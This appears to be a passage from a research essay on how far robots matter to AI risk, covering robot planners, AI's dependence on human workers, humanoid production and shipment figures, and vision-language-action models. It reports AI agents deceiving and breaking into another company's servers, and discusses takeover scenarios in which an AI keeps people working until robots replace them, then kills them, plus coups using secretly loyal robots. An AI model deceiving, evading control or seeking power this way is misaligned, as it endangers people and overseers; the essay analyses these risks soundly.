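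The planner is closely related to a chatbot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) states that it is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model that handles text, images, sound and video, and that it was trained on the Gemini 3.5 datasets plus data on physical reasoning. Some behaviour carries over too, as the planner complies with Google's rules on harmful content about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash does. It can also be used for tasks other than controlling robots. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* lists computer use, code execution and web search among its abilities, so a developer could use the same model to operate both a web browser and a humanoid.

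That is a serious answer to the objection because it shows that a single general model can act through both software and a humanlike body, once a developer connects it to each.

| | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | Figure's robots during the jump | Apollo 2 with Gemini Robotics 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike body | No | Yes | Yes |
| Acts without a person steering it | Yes | Yes, for one practised movement | Yes, for tasks of several minutes |
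| A general language model does the planning | Yes | No, people planned the jump | Yes |
| Can work on a computer | Yes | No | The planner can |
| Has broken into another company's servers | Yes | No | No |

However, the planner is only loosely connected to the robot's body, since it outputs only text. Physical actions come from a small movement model that runs on the robot and doesn't output text, according to Google DeepMind (2026). The planner doesn't need a humanoid, either. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) describe it directing Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, to fetch a snack. They also tested it with a person controlling the robot remotely while the AI did the planning. The robot image is therefore accurate in giving the AI a body, but it wrongly suggests that the AI is inside that body or needs that particular one.

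Google's Flash models are also built for speed and low cost, and are not the company's most capable. Researchers worry most about the strongest systems, so a humanoid running a Flash model only partly answers an objection about those systems.

Convergence would matter more if bad behavior carried over to robots as good behavior seems to. The deception that METR reported might then appear in a model that plans a robot's actions. That worry is reasonable, but METR's evidence is about software agents. Even if the worry is justified, it would not show that the body is the main route to harm, because a model with both a browser and a humanoid robot can still do most things faster with the browser.

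### Nothing like the Terminator

Some sceptics think this gives the robots too much credit. Lance Ulanoff predicted in TechRadar's *Robots in 2026* that in 2026 people would remotely control robots in other people's homes, and that little would remind anyone of the Terminator. The article opens with an Optimus that reached up to its head, as if taking off headphones, and then fell over. Ulanoff infers that the robot was copying a remote operator who was taking off a headset.

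The joke reflects two more general points, which Ulanoff takes from Brian Heater of a robotics trade association. Robots have far less data to learn from than language models do, a shortage that the roboticist Ken Goldberg calls the "100,000 year data gap". Tasks that look hard for a machine can also be easier than ones that look simple, and a robot that can do a backflip, for example, probably can't tie a tie.

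The example of the tie dates from before the 2026 models. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics 2 can tie knots and seal a ziplock bag with a five-fingered hand. It was released eight days after Musk said that no humanoid could do generalized tasks, and it makes his statement look too sweeping. But the general complaint still held. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, judged that dexterity still lagged, and Parada concedes that the robots need to move faster and more precisely. The planner also has limits. When Hansen and Xu tested how well it could tell which fifth of a task a robot had reached, it was right 57.4% of the time. That is much better than guessing and better than competing models, but a human worker would be expected to do better.

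Google's own rules support the same conclusion. They forbid customers to use the planner for safety-critical work, such as healthcare and transport, where a malfunction could foreseeably kill or injure someone. In tests, the planner behaved unlike the Terminator, stopping a humanoid when a person came near and restarting it only when the area was clear.

The partial-accuracy argument needs only that some humanlike machines act by themselves to some extent, and a slow robot with clumsy hands can do that. The sceptics are right that a picture of a fast, skilful and independent humanoid exaggerates, because none exists yet, but this is less convincing as an objection to partial accuracy. It also weakens with each better model, whereas the objection about different systems depends on which AI is in the robot. On November 10, a little over three months after Gemini Robotics 2, Google announced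 version 2.5. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model, and InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) lists dexterity first among the things it should improve.

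## The case that robots matter because AI still depends on human workers

If an AI killed or drove away the people who run power stations, repair power lines and make chips, its own computers would soon stop working. On the third view of the robot image, robots matter because AI could not outlast humanity until machines had taken over that work.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses the argument against a well-known passage by Yudkowsky, who compared losing to a powerful AI with everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. It replies that both sides can lose a conflict. The processors that run AI models last about five to seven years. Replacing them takes a chain of specialised suppliers around the world, and much of the know-how exists only in engineers' heads. The electricity grid would probably fail long before the processors wore out. An AI that killed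 everyone before it could run the grid and replace the processors itself would risk destroying itself too.

AI Impacts accepts that a very clever AI could work out how to run a chip factory, but points out that the AI would be staking its future on skills it had never tried. If it practised first, people would have a good chance of noticing, because making semiconductors is much harder to hide than lying about its goals. One reader complained that the post never considers how the AI might solve these problems, and so misses partial solutions. The complaint seems fair, since an AI could stockpile spare chips and run far fewer copies of itself, which might keep it running for some years.

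Ajeya Cotra, who helped METR investigate the July break-in, proposed a strict test of AI self-sufficiency at the start of 2026. AI systems pass if, were every human to die suddenly, they could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely, using the chips, power stations and robots already in place. Besides keeping existing computers running, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up buildings and power plants for the chips. A model that could run a power station does not count if people still run all the power stations. Cotra expects companies to hand over such work soon after AI can do it, and thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years.

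Cotra says AI systems would need to be self-sufficient to do without people, but could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while people still did essential physical jobs.

### Four things an AI would need to cause extinction

RAND, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, also found that AI depends on human workers, though it started from a different question. Michael Vermeer, a scientist there, worked with an engineer and a mathematician on the study, which RAND published in May 2025. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to prove it wrong. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

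Vermeer describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. Engineered diseases were a plausible threat, but a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and isolated communities would shut themselves off. The team also found that a few hundred megatons of certain greenhouse gases, much more powerful than carbon dioxide, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. To carry out any of these plans, an AI would need:

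- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people to support it

Robots bear most directly on the last of these. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling it the ability to operate "without human maintainers". In the disease scenario, the AI would also need either human help or "generally capable robotics" to act physically. The researchers imagined it spraying a virus from drones, and judged that the infrastructure behind today's AI would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died, leaving the AI without power while it still had survivors to find.

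AI Impacts concedes that its argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals, since only such an AI has a reason to stay running. RAND's argument also applies to an AI that doesn't care about its own survival. Killing the last survivors takes work after society has collapsed, so something has to be running to do it. Greenhouse gases seem to be a partial exception, because they stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years and would go on heating the planet after the AI had stopped. An AI indifferent to its own survival could also kill billions of people without robots to maintain it, even if it didn't cause extinction.

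### How long it would take to replace the workers

Nobody seems to have counted the people who keep AI running. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots for years, debate when AI could run without human workers. Cotra guesses that it now depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee does not dispute this.

Suppose, as an invented example, that AI depends on 10 million workers who each work 2,000 hours a year, or 20 billion hours in total. Suppose also that one robot does as much in a year as a person does in 1,500 hours, because it can work at night but is slow and spends time charging and under repair. Replacing the workers would then take about 13.3 million robots.

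The table shows how long factories would need to make that many robots, and how long they would need if AI depended on 50 million workers instead. It starts from 80,000 robots a year because companies now make humanoids in the tens of thousands.

| Robots made | Years to replace 10 million workers | Years to replace 50 million workers |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 every year | 167 | 833 |
| 1 million every year | 13 | 67 |
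| 80,000 in the first year, then twice as many each year | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| 80,000 in the first year, then four times as many each year | 4.3 | 5.5 |

How long robots would take to replace these workers depends mostly on how fast robot production grows. Replacing five times as many workers would take five times as long if output stayed level, but only about 14 months longer if output quadrupled every year. At that growth rate, if the robots worked only a quarter of the hours assumed, replacement would take one year longer. Early totals would also make replacement look further away than it is, because most of the robots would be built near the end. Three years into the last scenario in the table, with a little over a year to go, factories would have made only an eighth of the robots needed for 10 million workers.

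The table makes the first two scenarios look better than they are because it assumes that robots never wear out. If robots lasted five years, making a million a year would keep at most 5 million in service, and making 80,000 a year would keep at most 400,000. Neither fleet would ever be large enough to replace 10 million people. With quadrupling output, the fleet would replace 10 million people before the first robots wore out.

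In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) found that production of humanoids doubled about every six months from 2022 to 2025, or roughly quadrupled each year. They think the trend is probably an anomaly, because it began from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing rather than for useful work.

Parts would also run short. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, and current world output would be enough for roughly 500,000 humanoids a year. In the fastest scenario, factories would need more than twice that many reducers by the third year. But suppliers can expand. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. If output in the example quadrupled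 until it hit a ceiling of 3 million a year, the wait would grow from 4.3 years to about seven. With a ceiling of 10 million, it would be 4.7 years.

### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, and they mostly leave out the possibility that robots would help to build more robots. That possibility is the subject of Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*. They work at Forethought, a research organisation, and use the term for a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect three stages:

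1. AI directs human workers, for instance through phones with cameras and microphones. Physical output might rise about tenfold, because average workers would come closer to the best ones, firms would be better run, and people who had lost office jobs would take up manual work.
2. Robots and other machines replace the human workers, so factories can multiply without them.
3. Very small machines do the building. They could multiply much faster than large ones, as bacteria do.

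The first stage needs smarter software but not better robots, so it could come early. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that in the second stage, the number of robots would at first double about once a year. They reach this estimate in two ways. First, American manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the value of its buildings and equipment, so factories that made only more factories would double in roughly two years, and good management by AI might halve that time. Second, a robot that cost $100,000 and did $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. But at that pace robots would soon fill the existing factories, and the cost and delay of building new ones raise the estimate to about a year.

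Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that both calculations are rough. The first assumes all equipment could grow at the average rate, but one item that is harder to expand, perhaps the machines that print chips, could delay everything else. The latest doubling of the world's robots took six years. A doubling time of one year would still put the example on the third line of the table, at a little over seven years, and Davidson and Hadshar expect the pace to increase as manufacturers gain experience.

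The scenario AI 2027 tells a story in which this happens. In the darker of its two endings, an AI called Agent-5 is far more intelligent than any person by 2028. It frightens the American armed forces with talk of Chinese weapons, and the government sets up special economic zones where the AI plans everything. People who have lost their jobs flock there for very high pay. Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses, down to the details of building each factory. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month, enough to make the 13.3 million in the example in just over a year. People live comfortably on a generous basic income until mid-2030, when Agent-5's successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons and drones hunt down the survivors.

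The AI keeps people working until robots can replace them, and attacks only afterwards. A forum post, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, describes a similar order, in which an AI takes over a country, builds its robots and only then releases the weapons.

The scenario reaches a million robots a month, which is four times the highest rate that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable for humanoids, and does so two years earlier. The comparison is a bit unfair, since the scenario also counts other kinds of robot and relies on an AI that designs better ones. The scenario's timetable may also be too early. It says AI can do the work of the best human programmers by March 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write it, put a similar milestone in mid-2028 in a 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, although that was more than a year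 earlier than his previous estimate.

AI Impacts expected people to notice an AI that was learning to support itself. In *AI 2027*, everybody can see the factories, and early investors become trillionaires. According to Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to build such an economy would be enormous, because whoever built it first would gain huge economic and military advantages. The fifth claim in the robot image, that the threat can be seen, would be true of the machines in this story, but seeing them would not help much if people took them for good news.

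### The jobs that robots would do last

Lee thinks this will take far longer. His median estimate for self-sufficiency is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from Starship delivered lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere.

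Lee thinks humanoids lack dexterity and durability. Their hands are much worse than human hands, particularly at judging how hard to grip. The robots also break down too often and cost too much to repair, while a human body can work for decades. Cotra suspects that poor software is the bigger problem. If so, better models could make existing robot bodies useful quite suddenly. Gemini Robotics 2 can tie knots, which supports Cotra's view but doesn't show how long the hand will last.

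They also disagree about how hard it would be to replace workers' practical knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because so much depends on knowing which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI on many of these jobs because automating them is profitable, and that a capable enough system could learn the rest by trial and error.

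The table above counts an hour of work the same wherever it is done, but Lee's examples show that location matters. Someone has to climb the telephone pole, crawl under the floor with the cable, or be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine jams. Robots that could do 99% of every job would save a huge number of hours, but a person would still have to be on call almost everywhere.

Cotra thinks that whether AI could take over depends on how many people it still needs. An AI that needed a million people would have to keep the cooperation of a large part of society, whereas one that needed a few hundred could rely on a small group of willing or coerced helpers. Lee doubts that AI would go through a stage of needing only thousands of people. He argues that if a thousand human bodies were enough, unreliable humanoids could do the same work, with the AI constantly repairing or replacing them.

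Robots don't need to look human to make AI less dependent on people. Lee expects driverless trucks and arms bolted to factory floors to do most of the automated work because they are cheaper and more durable than humanoids. He therefore sees a rapid rise in humanoids as a warning sign that machines are taking over the odd jobs that specialised robots leave to people. Davidson and Hadshar expect humanoids to be common at first, because most equipment is built for human hands, but they expect other shapes to prove more efficient later. Cotra adds that AI might skip robots of this kind and use tiny, partly biological machines. The third view therefore supports the robot image's first claim, that advanced AI has a body, better than its second, that the body is humanlike.

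*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a second RAND paper that Vermeer later worked on, warns that a single software update could put millions of mobile, dexterous robots in an enemy's service, and advises designers to favour specialised robots. Lee's reasoning suggests that specialised robots would also keep AI dependent on people for the odd jobs. The paper also raises a problem that the dependence argument tends to miss, which is that if robots take over repair work, few people may still know how to restore the power after an attack. People would then come to depend on machines that depended less on them.

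### Keeping people at work

An AI might not need robots if it could keep people in their jobs, but it would have to do this for years and across whole industries, which is harder than hiring someone for an afternoon. AI Impacts says that an AI could in principle enslave or perfectly persuade the people with the right skills. It thinks this would be much harder than winning over a few people the AI had chosen, because the AI could not choose whom it needed, and the people it needed live all over the world.

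Pay looks more promising than either. People at a power station rarely know much about who ultimately owns it, and they go to work because the job pays their rent. If an AI gained control of a company or a government without open violence and kept paying wages, most workers would have no particular reason to stop working. Agent-5 does roughly this in *AI 2027*.

The dependence argument is therefore strongest against an AI that starts by killing people and weakest against one that takes over quietly. The second kind could also wait, as a commenter under *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out, because once people have lost control they will probably not get it back. The AI could use human workers until it had built their replacements.

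Threats are harder to keep up. An AI without bodies could freeze bank accounts, publish secrets or cut off a town's electricity. But if the engineers at a power station walked out together, harming them would only worsen the station's shortage of engineers. Slave-owners and occupying armies have forced people to work for years, but they used guards. An AI would have to find human guards or build robot ones.

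### Rulers who no longer need soldiers

A human ruler similarly depends on human guards, and robots could remove that dependence too. This argument is separate from the one about AI self-sufficiency, because here the AI may do exactly what its owner wants.

The argument starts from the fact that even dictators need other people to hold on to power. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the argument, points out that soldiers have to use the force and civil servants have to run the government, and both can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

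Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. A head of state or military commander could replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person. The head of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into AI systems, for instance into military robots that officials believed they controlled. A few people could also keep the most powerful AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup or hack their opponents. Forethought considers leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to attempt a coup.

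Software could replace the civil servants, analysts and planners without robots. Replacing soldiers and police would take robots, because someone has to physically keep people out of a parliament. That makes Musk's wish for a "strong influence" over Tesla's robot army seem more serious than it did as a remark about shareholder votes, although Optimus is a long way from being able to guard a parliament.

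Soldiers can refuse orders, and engineers can train a model to refuse some too, as Google did with its robot planner. An army could insist on robots that refused to fire on a crowd. But whoever controls the training can remove that refusal from every robot at once, while a general who wants obedient human soldiers has to find or persuade them, and some of them may reveal the plan. Still, a plotter could not be sure that the robots would obey. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not following OpenAI's instructions, and a robot army with a similar fault would be dangerous to anyone near it.

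A coup would also take far fewer robots than self-sufficiency, because the plotters would not have to replace the people who mine copper or make chips. They would need enough armed machines to hold some important buildings for a few days, and could then use them against striking workers. Thousands in the right places might be enough. The machines would not need to be humanoid, since armed drones and vehicles could do much of the work, though legs and hands would help with stairs and doors.

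In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether a country could lose the race to build advanced AI but still win the race to build factories. Over time, a government that won the race to build factories would have a growing supply of robot workers as well as robot soldiers. It would have less to fear from general strikes, which have brought down governments that had plenty of loyal troops.

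## How many humanoid robots exist and what work they do

By the autumn of 2026, companies had shipped a little over 50,000 humanoid robots, most of them that year, and nobody yet had enough to run a power grid or hold a parliament building. By most accounts, the main customers were laboratories, schools and people putting on shows. The number is uncertain because analysts disagree about what counts as a humanoid and makers choose what to disclose.

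### Counting humanoids

Three research firms give different estimates of worldwide humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global estimates 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000. IDC estimates nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026).

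Chinese industry bodies claim many more. One alliance credits Chinese makers alone with over 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 gives the highest figure, more than 40,000 from China (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*).

The three research firms also estimate shipments by the two largest makers, the Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree. Subtracting these from the totals gives a rough figure for all other makers.

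| Who counted | All makers | AgiBot | Unitree | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
| Counterpoint Research | 22,000 | 9,700 | 7,000 | 5,300 |
| IDC | 25,000 | 8,600 | 5,000 | 11,400 |

IDC has the highest total of the three firms, despite having the lowest figure for Unitree, because it counts more than twice as many robots from smaller makers as the other firms do. The Committee of 100's total is hard to reconcile with any of them. For that total to be right, other Chinese makers would have had to ship more than 23,000 robots in six months, even using the highest estimates for AgiBot and Unitree. That is over four times what Counterpoint's figures leave for everyone else.

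Small makers could have been missed, since a Chinese vice-minister said the country released more than 330 humanoid products in 2025 (CGTN, 2026). A looser definition of a humanoid seems a likelier explanation, but the committee did not disclose how it counted, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026).

These totals depend on how "humanoid" is defined, and some of the robots in them have no legs. Counterpoint includes Galbot, a Chinese company whose S1 has two arms on a wheeled base. Unitree leaves wheeled robots out of its totals and has advised against adding different kinds of robot together (Unitree, 2026). Many of the robots are also small. Of the roughly 5,200 humanoids that AgiBot shipped in 2025, IDC classed only 1,300 as full-size. Unitree's G1 is about 1.3 metres tall, the height of an eight-year-old child.

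Even one company's output for one year can be hard to determine. The research firm Omdia estimated that Unitree shipped about 4,200 humanoids in 2025, according to Shen, in *Unitree says 2025 humanoid robot shipments topped 5,500, beating forecasts*. Unitree replied in January 2026 that it had delivered more than 5,500 and produced more than 6,500. According to its later prospectus, quoted by 廖, it built 5,716 and shipped 5,511, but recorded sales of only 5,215 because some customers had not yet formally accepted their robots. The two production figures differ by about 800, perhaps because Unitree used different definitions of a finished robot.

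Analysts also differ on whether to count robots that stay with their maker. Morgan Stanley's forecasts cover only sales to outsiders, and omit prototypes, trials and robots for a company's own use, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Counterpoint counted 16,000 "installations" in 2025, and Tesla had nearly 5% of them, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). That would be close to 800 robots, although Tesla had not begun deliveries to outside customers. Morgan Stanley's rule would exclude most or all of them.

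The newest count, from Counterpoint, puts humanoid robot shipments at more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to the Russian news report *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (Infox.ru, 2026). Adding the 16,000 from 2025 makes about 54,000 in 21 months. Using other firms' totals for 2025 would change this only slightly, since Omdia counted just over 13,000 (Fortune, 2026) and IDC more than 18,000 (World Internet Conference, 2026). Earlier years add little. Unitree, for example, had sold only a few hundred humanoids before 2025.

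Those 54,000 robots are about 0.4% of the 13.3 million needed to replace AI's human workers in the earlier example. Even that percentage overstates how much of the work they could do, because it counts a reception robot as a replacement for an electrician.

Ordinary factory robots outnumber the humanoids shipped by roughly 90 to 1. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) reported that a record 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, and that factories installed more than 600,000 of them that year. The federation counts only programmable manipulators with at least three axes of movement, which are usually arms bolted to the floor.

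### Laboratories, stages and lobbies

According to Counterpoint, more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or data production, in which people guide robots through tasks so that engineers can train models on the recordings. About 19% were for service and guidance, such as working in shops and showing visitors around. Another 13% were for manufacturing and 5% for warehouses and logistics, together about 4,000 robots.

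IDC's breakdown is similar, with 69% of shipments going to laboratories, classrooms, exhibitions and government data centres, down from about 84% a year earlier. Smart Analytics Global, however, says that more than 70% went to industrial and commercial users. Much of the disagreement may come from how analysts define "commercial". One analyst could put a robot hired to dance in a shopping centre in that category, while another could count it as entertainment.

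Service work is growing fast. The Chinese maker UBTECH's market share rose from about 4% in the first half of the year to almost 20% in the third quarter, which works out at around 3,200 robots in three months. Infox.ru attributes the increase to a new series designed to interact with visitors. AgiBot's robots at the Chimelong theme parks in China could number nearly 1,000 by the end of 2026, and at least one has demonstrated a tea ceremony.

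UBTECH's larger Walker robots are meant for industry. Teams of them have moved, sorted, assembled and inspected parts on trial production lines. A Walker S2 costs more than $240,000, nearly 18 times as much as Unitree's G1, according to Tech Buzz China's *Unitree Can Build the Body, Can It Build the Mind?*. UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 and raised its target for the Walker S series to 5,000 for 2026.

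Most humanoids in industry are still being tested. Counterpoint's analysts expect wider use in the first half of 2027, mainly by logistics companies and makers of electronics and cars. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, cites an assessment that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". A factory might accept that efficiency from a cheap machine that works all night, but a $240,000 humanoid is harder to justify when an ordinary robot arm can do the same job.

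### Who buys from Unitree

Unitree had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids by August 12, 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). It must have made between 11,000 and 12,000 of them since the start of the year, but the three research firms put its shipments for the first half at only 5,000 to 7,000. Production in the six weeks after June explains part of the difference. The remaining robots were presumably in storage, on their way to customers or in use at Unitree, unless the firms have undercounted its shipments again.

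Low prices have helped sales. The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026) reports that the company cut the starting price of its R1 from 39,900 yuan to 29,900 yuan (about $4,300) in June 2026. At that price, a university department can buy one without a clear plan for using it.

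Universities and other research and teaching customers account for 73.6% of Unitree's revenue from humanoids, and industry for only about 9%, according to eWeek. Unitree's prospectus, as quoted by Tech Buzz China, says that industrial revenue "mainly came from enterprise reception and tour-guide use". Live in the Future's *The World's Most Profitable Humanoid Robot Company Makes 60% of Its Money*, an anonymous article and a weaker source, quotes the prospectus as putting tour guides at 50% to 70% of industrial revenue. If that range and the 9% figure are both right, all other industrial uses, including factory work and inspection, bring in between 3% and 5% of Unitree's humanoid revenue.

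Some customers are trying the robots at harder jobs. Japan Airlines is testing G1s for loading baggage and moving cargo at Tokyo's Haneda Airport. China Daily reports that the trial will run through 2028, which suggests that the airline does not expect to replace its baggage handlers soon.

Unitree plans a factory that could make 75,000 humanoids a year, more than Counterpoint expects worldwide in 2026. But capacity only sets an upper limit on sales, and many current customers are researchers who may need only a few robots each.

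### Tesla's production line

Tesla has made far fewer humanoid robots than its publicity might suggest. Omdia placed Tesla among companies that each shipped between 150 and 500 humanoids in 2025, according to CGTN (2026). In March 2025, Elon Musk had told employees that he hoped to build about 5,000 Optimus robots by December.

In October 2026 Musk said that "early production" had started at Tesla's plant in Fremont, California, and that most of a line able to make a million robots a year was in place. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that he expected to need "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate and planned to start shipping to customers in 2027. Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027* (October 2026) treated the 2027 shipping date as another delay after a series of missed targets. In December Musk put large-scale production at around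 the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*.

A million robots a year would be about 20 times Counterpoint's forecast for all makers in 2026. It would also be twice as many as the world's current output of reducers could supply, according to Denain and Rivière's figures. Tesla knows how to build complicated machines in very large numbers, so the production line is believable. But Musk has a poor record of meeting his dates, and zero is a safe figure for the number of Optimus robots working outside Tesla in 2026.

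### Figure's year at BMW

The best-documented factory job for a humanoid is probably Figure F.02's work at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks and bins and placed them on a fixture, where other robots welded them. According to 智东西's *Figure03机器人入驻宝马美国工厂，执行真实物流工作* (2026), a Chinese report based on Figure's announcement, the F.02 worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, for a total of more than 1,250 hours, and loaded more than 90,000 parts, which went into over 30,000 cars.

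These figures are slightly inconsistent. The pilot lasted 11 months according to the Chinese report, but ten according to other accounts.

| | Ten months | Eleven months |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, ignoring holidays | about 217 | about 239 |
| Hours if every weekday had a ten-hour shift | 2,170 | 2,390 |
| Hours Figure reports | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Average per weekday | 5.8 hours | 5.2 hours |

So the robot averaged between five and six hours per weekday, a little over half a shift. It may have started with short sessions and worked full shifts only later, or it may have stood idle on many days. If two or more robots shared the hours, each averaged less.

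While it was running, the robot loaded about 72 parts an hour, a respectable pace for a production line. But 1,250 hours is less than two-thirds of a full-time employee's year, and the job was to move a few kinds of part a short distance. We also can't tell from the hours how often a person had to step in.

In June 2026, Figure announced that its next model, the Figure 03, had arrived at the same plant for a less predictable job. It picks out parts and puts them in the right slots for the assembly line, and it also pulls heavy carts. The carts and bins never stop in exactly the same place, and parts may be rotated or partly hidden, so the robot has to look and adjust each time. A vision-language-action model called Helix 02 controls its whole body.

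### People behind the robots

At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests. TechRadar concludes that people in headsets were probably controlling all the robots. Guests who talked with one were therefore most likely talking to a Tesla employee.

1X, which makes a home robot called NEO, was more open about this. When it began taking orders in October 2025, at $20,000 each, it let buyers choose to have a 1X employee steer the robot through chores it had not yet learned. According to TechRadar, early reports on the test version suggested that NEO relied heavily on this help for most of what it could do. Customers therefore had to be comfortable with a stranger seeing inside their home through the robot's cameras. 1X could use recordings of the chores to train NEO to do more by itself, which should reduce the need for human help.

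Tech Buzz China notes that Unitree's videos often show teleoperated robots too, and argues that industrial customers will not accept teleoperation. It could still make sense for dangerous jobs, or where the operator works in a place with much lower wages. For ordinary factory work, it mostly means buying an expensive robot while still paying a worker.

In data production, people control the robots to make the recordings that are the product. These robots count as shipped and are arguably at work, although many do very little without a person guiding them.

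### From built to working unaided

A sentence such as "there are 50,000 humanoids at work" runs together four quantities that are quite different in size:

- Built: AgiBot had made 20,000 by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). With Unitree's 18,000, two companies account for 38,000. Some robots no longer exist, including most of Figure's F.02s, which it sent to a foundry.
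- Shipped: about 54,000 from all makers between January 2025 and September 2026, on Counterpoint's figures.
- Working: about 8,000 of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 were for factories, warehouses and service jobs. Performers would add several thousand more. These are the uses that buyers had in mind, so the total includes robots still on trial.
- Working unaided: nobody seems to have published a count. Tech Buzz China's view is that no company has yet reliably solved useful autonomous work.

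The last quantity matters most for the robot image and is the hardest to define. A dancing robot may need no operator, but someone has chosen its steps in advance. A robot tour guide in a company lobby follows something close to a script. The F.02 at BMW decided more for itself, but only within one narrow task.

The count is good evidence that humanlike robots exist but poor evidence that they are typical. About 99 in 100 factory robots are not humanoid. Even Unitree sold about six four-legged robots for every humanoid between 2023 and 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). The humanoids people are most likely to meet are also rather unlike the Terminator, since many are child-sized and their job is to be friendly.

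Shipping figures give less support to the claim that advanced AI has a body, because they count robots regardless of what controls them. According to Tech Buzz China, Unitree acknowledges in its prospectus that customers largely supply the intelligence themselves. The same G1 robot might run a capable model in one laboratory and be operated by a student with hand controllers in another, and it would count as one humanoid either way.

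## How far robots can act on their own in unfamiliar places

Tests of the models show what robots can do on their own better than shipping figures do. The most informative recent tests put robots in places they had never been and recorded how often they finished a job without help. Researchers call a test zero-shot when the training data doesn't include the places or objects and the model gets no further training there.

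### From camera images to movements

Most of the robots in these tests run a vision-language-action model (VLA). Physical Intelligence, an American company, described one called π0.7 in unusual detail in April 2026. As Ai, Amin and colleagues explain in *π0.7* (2026), it works in roughly five steps:

1. The robot sends the model images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, along with a few frames from the previous seconds and the current positions of its joints.
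2. The model also receives a written instruction. If a person asks for something broad, such as cleaning the kitchen, a second model of the same design breaks it into short steps such as opening the fridge door.
3. A vision-language network encodes all this, turning the images and words into numbers that represent what is in the scene and what the instruction refers to. Google had already trained this network on pictures and text, so it could recognise a fridge before it ever controlled a robot.
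4. A smaller network, the action expert, uses those numbers to produce 50 consecutive commands for the arms and grippers.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model then supplies a new set of 50 based on newer images.

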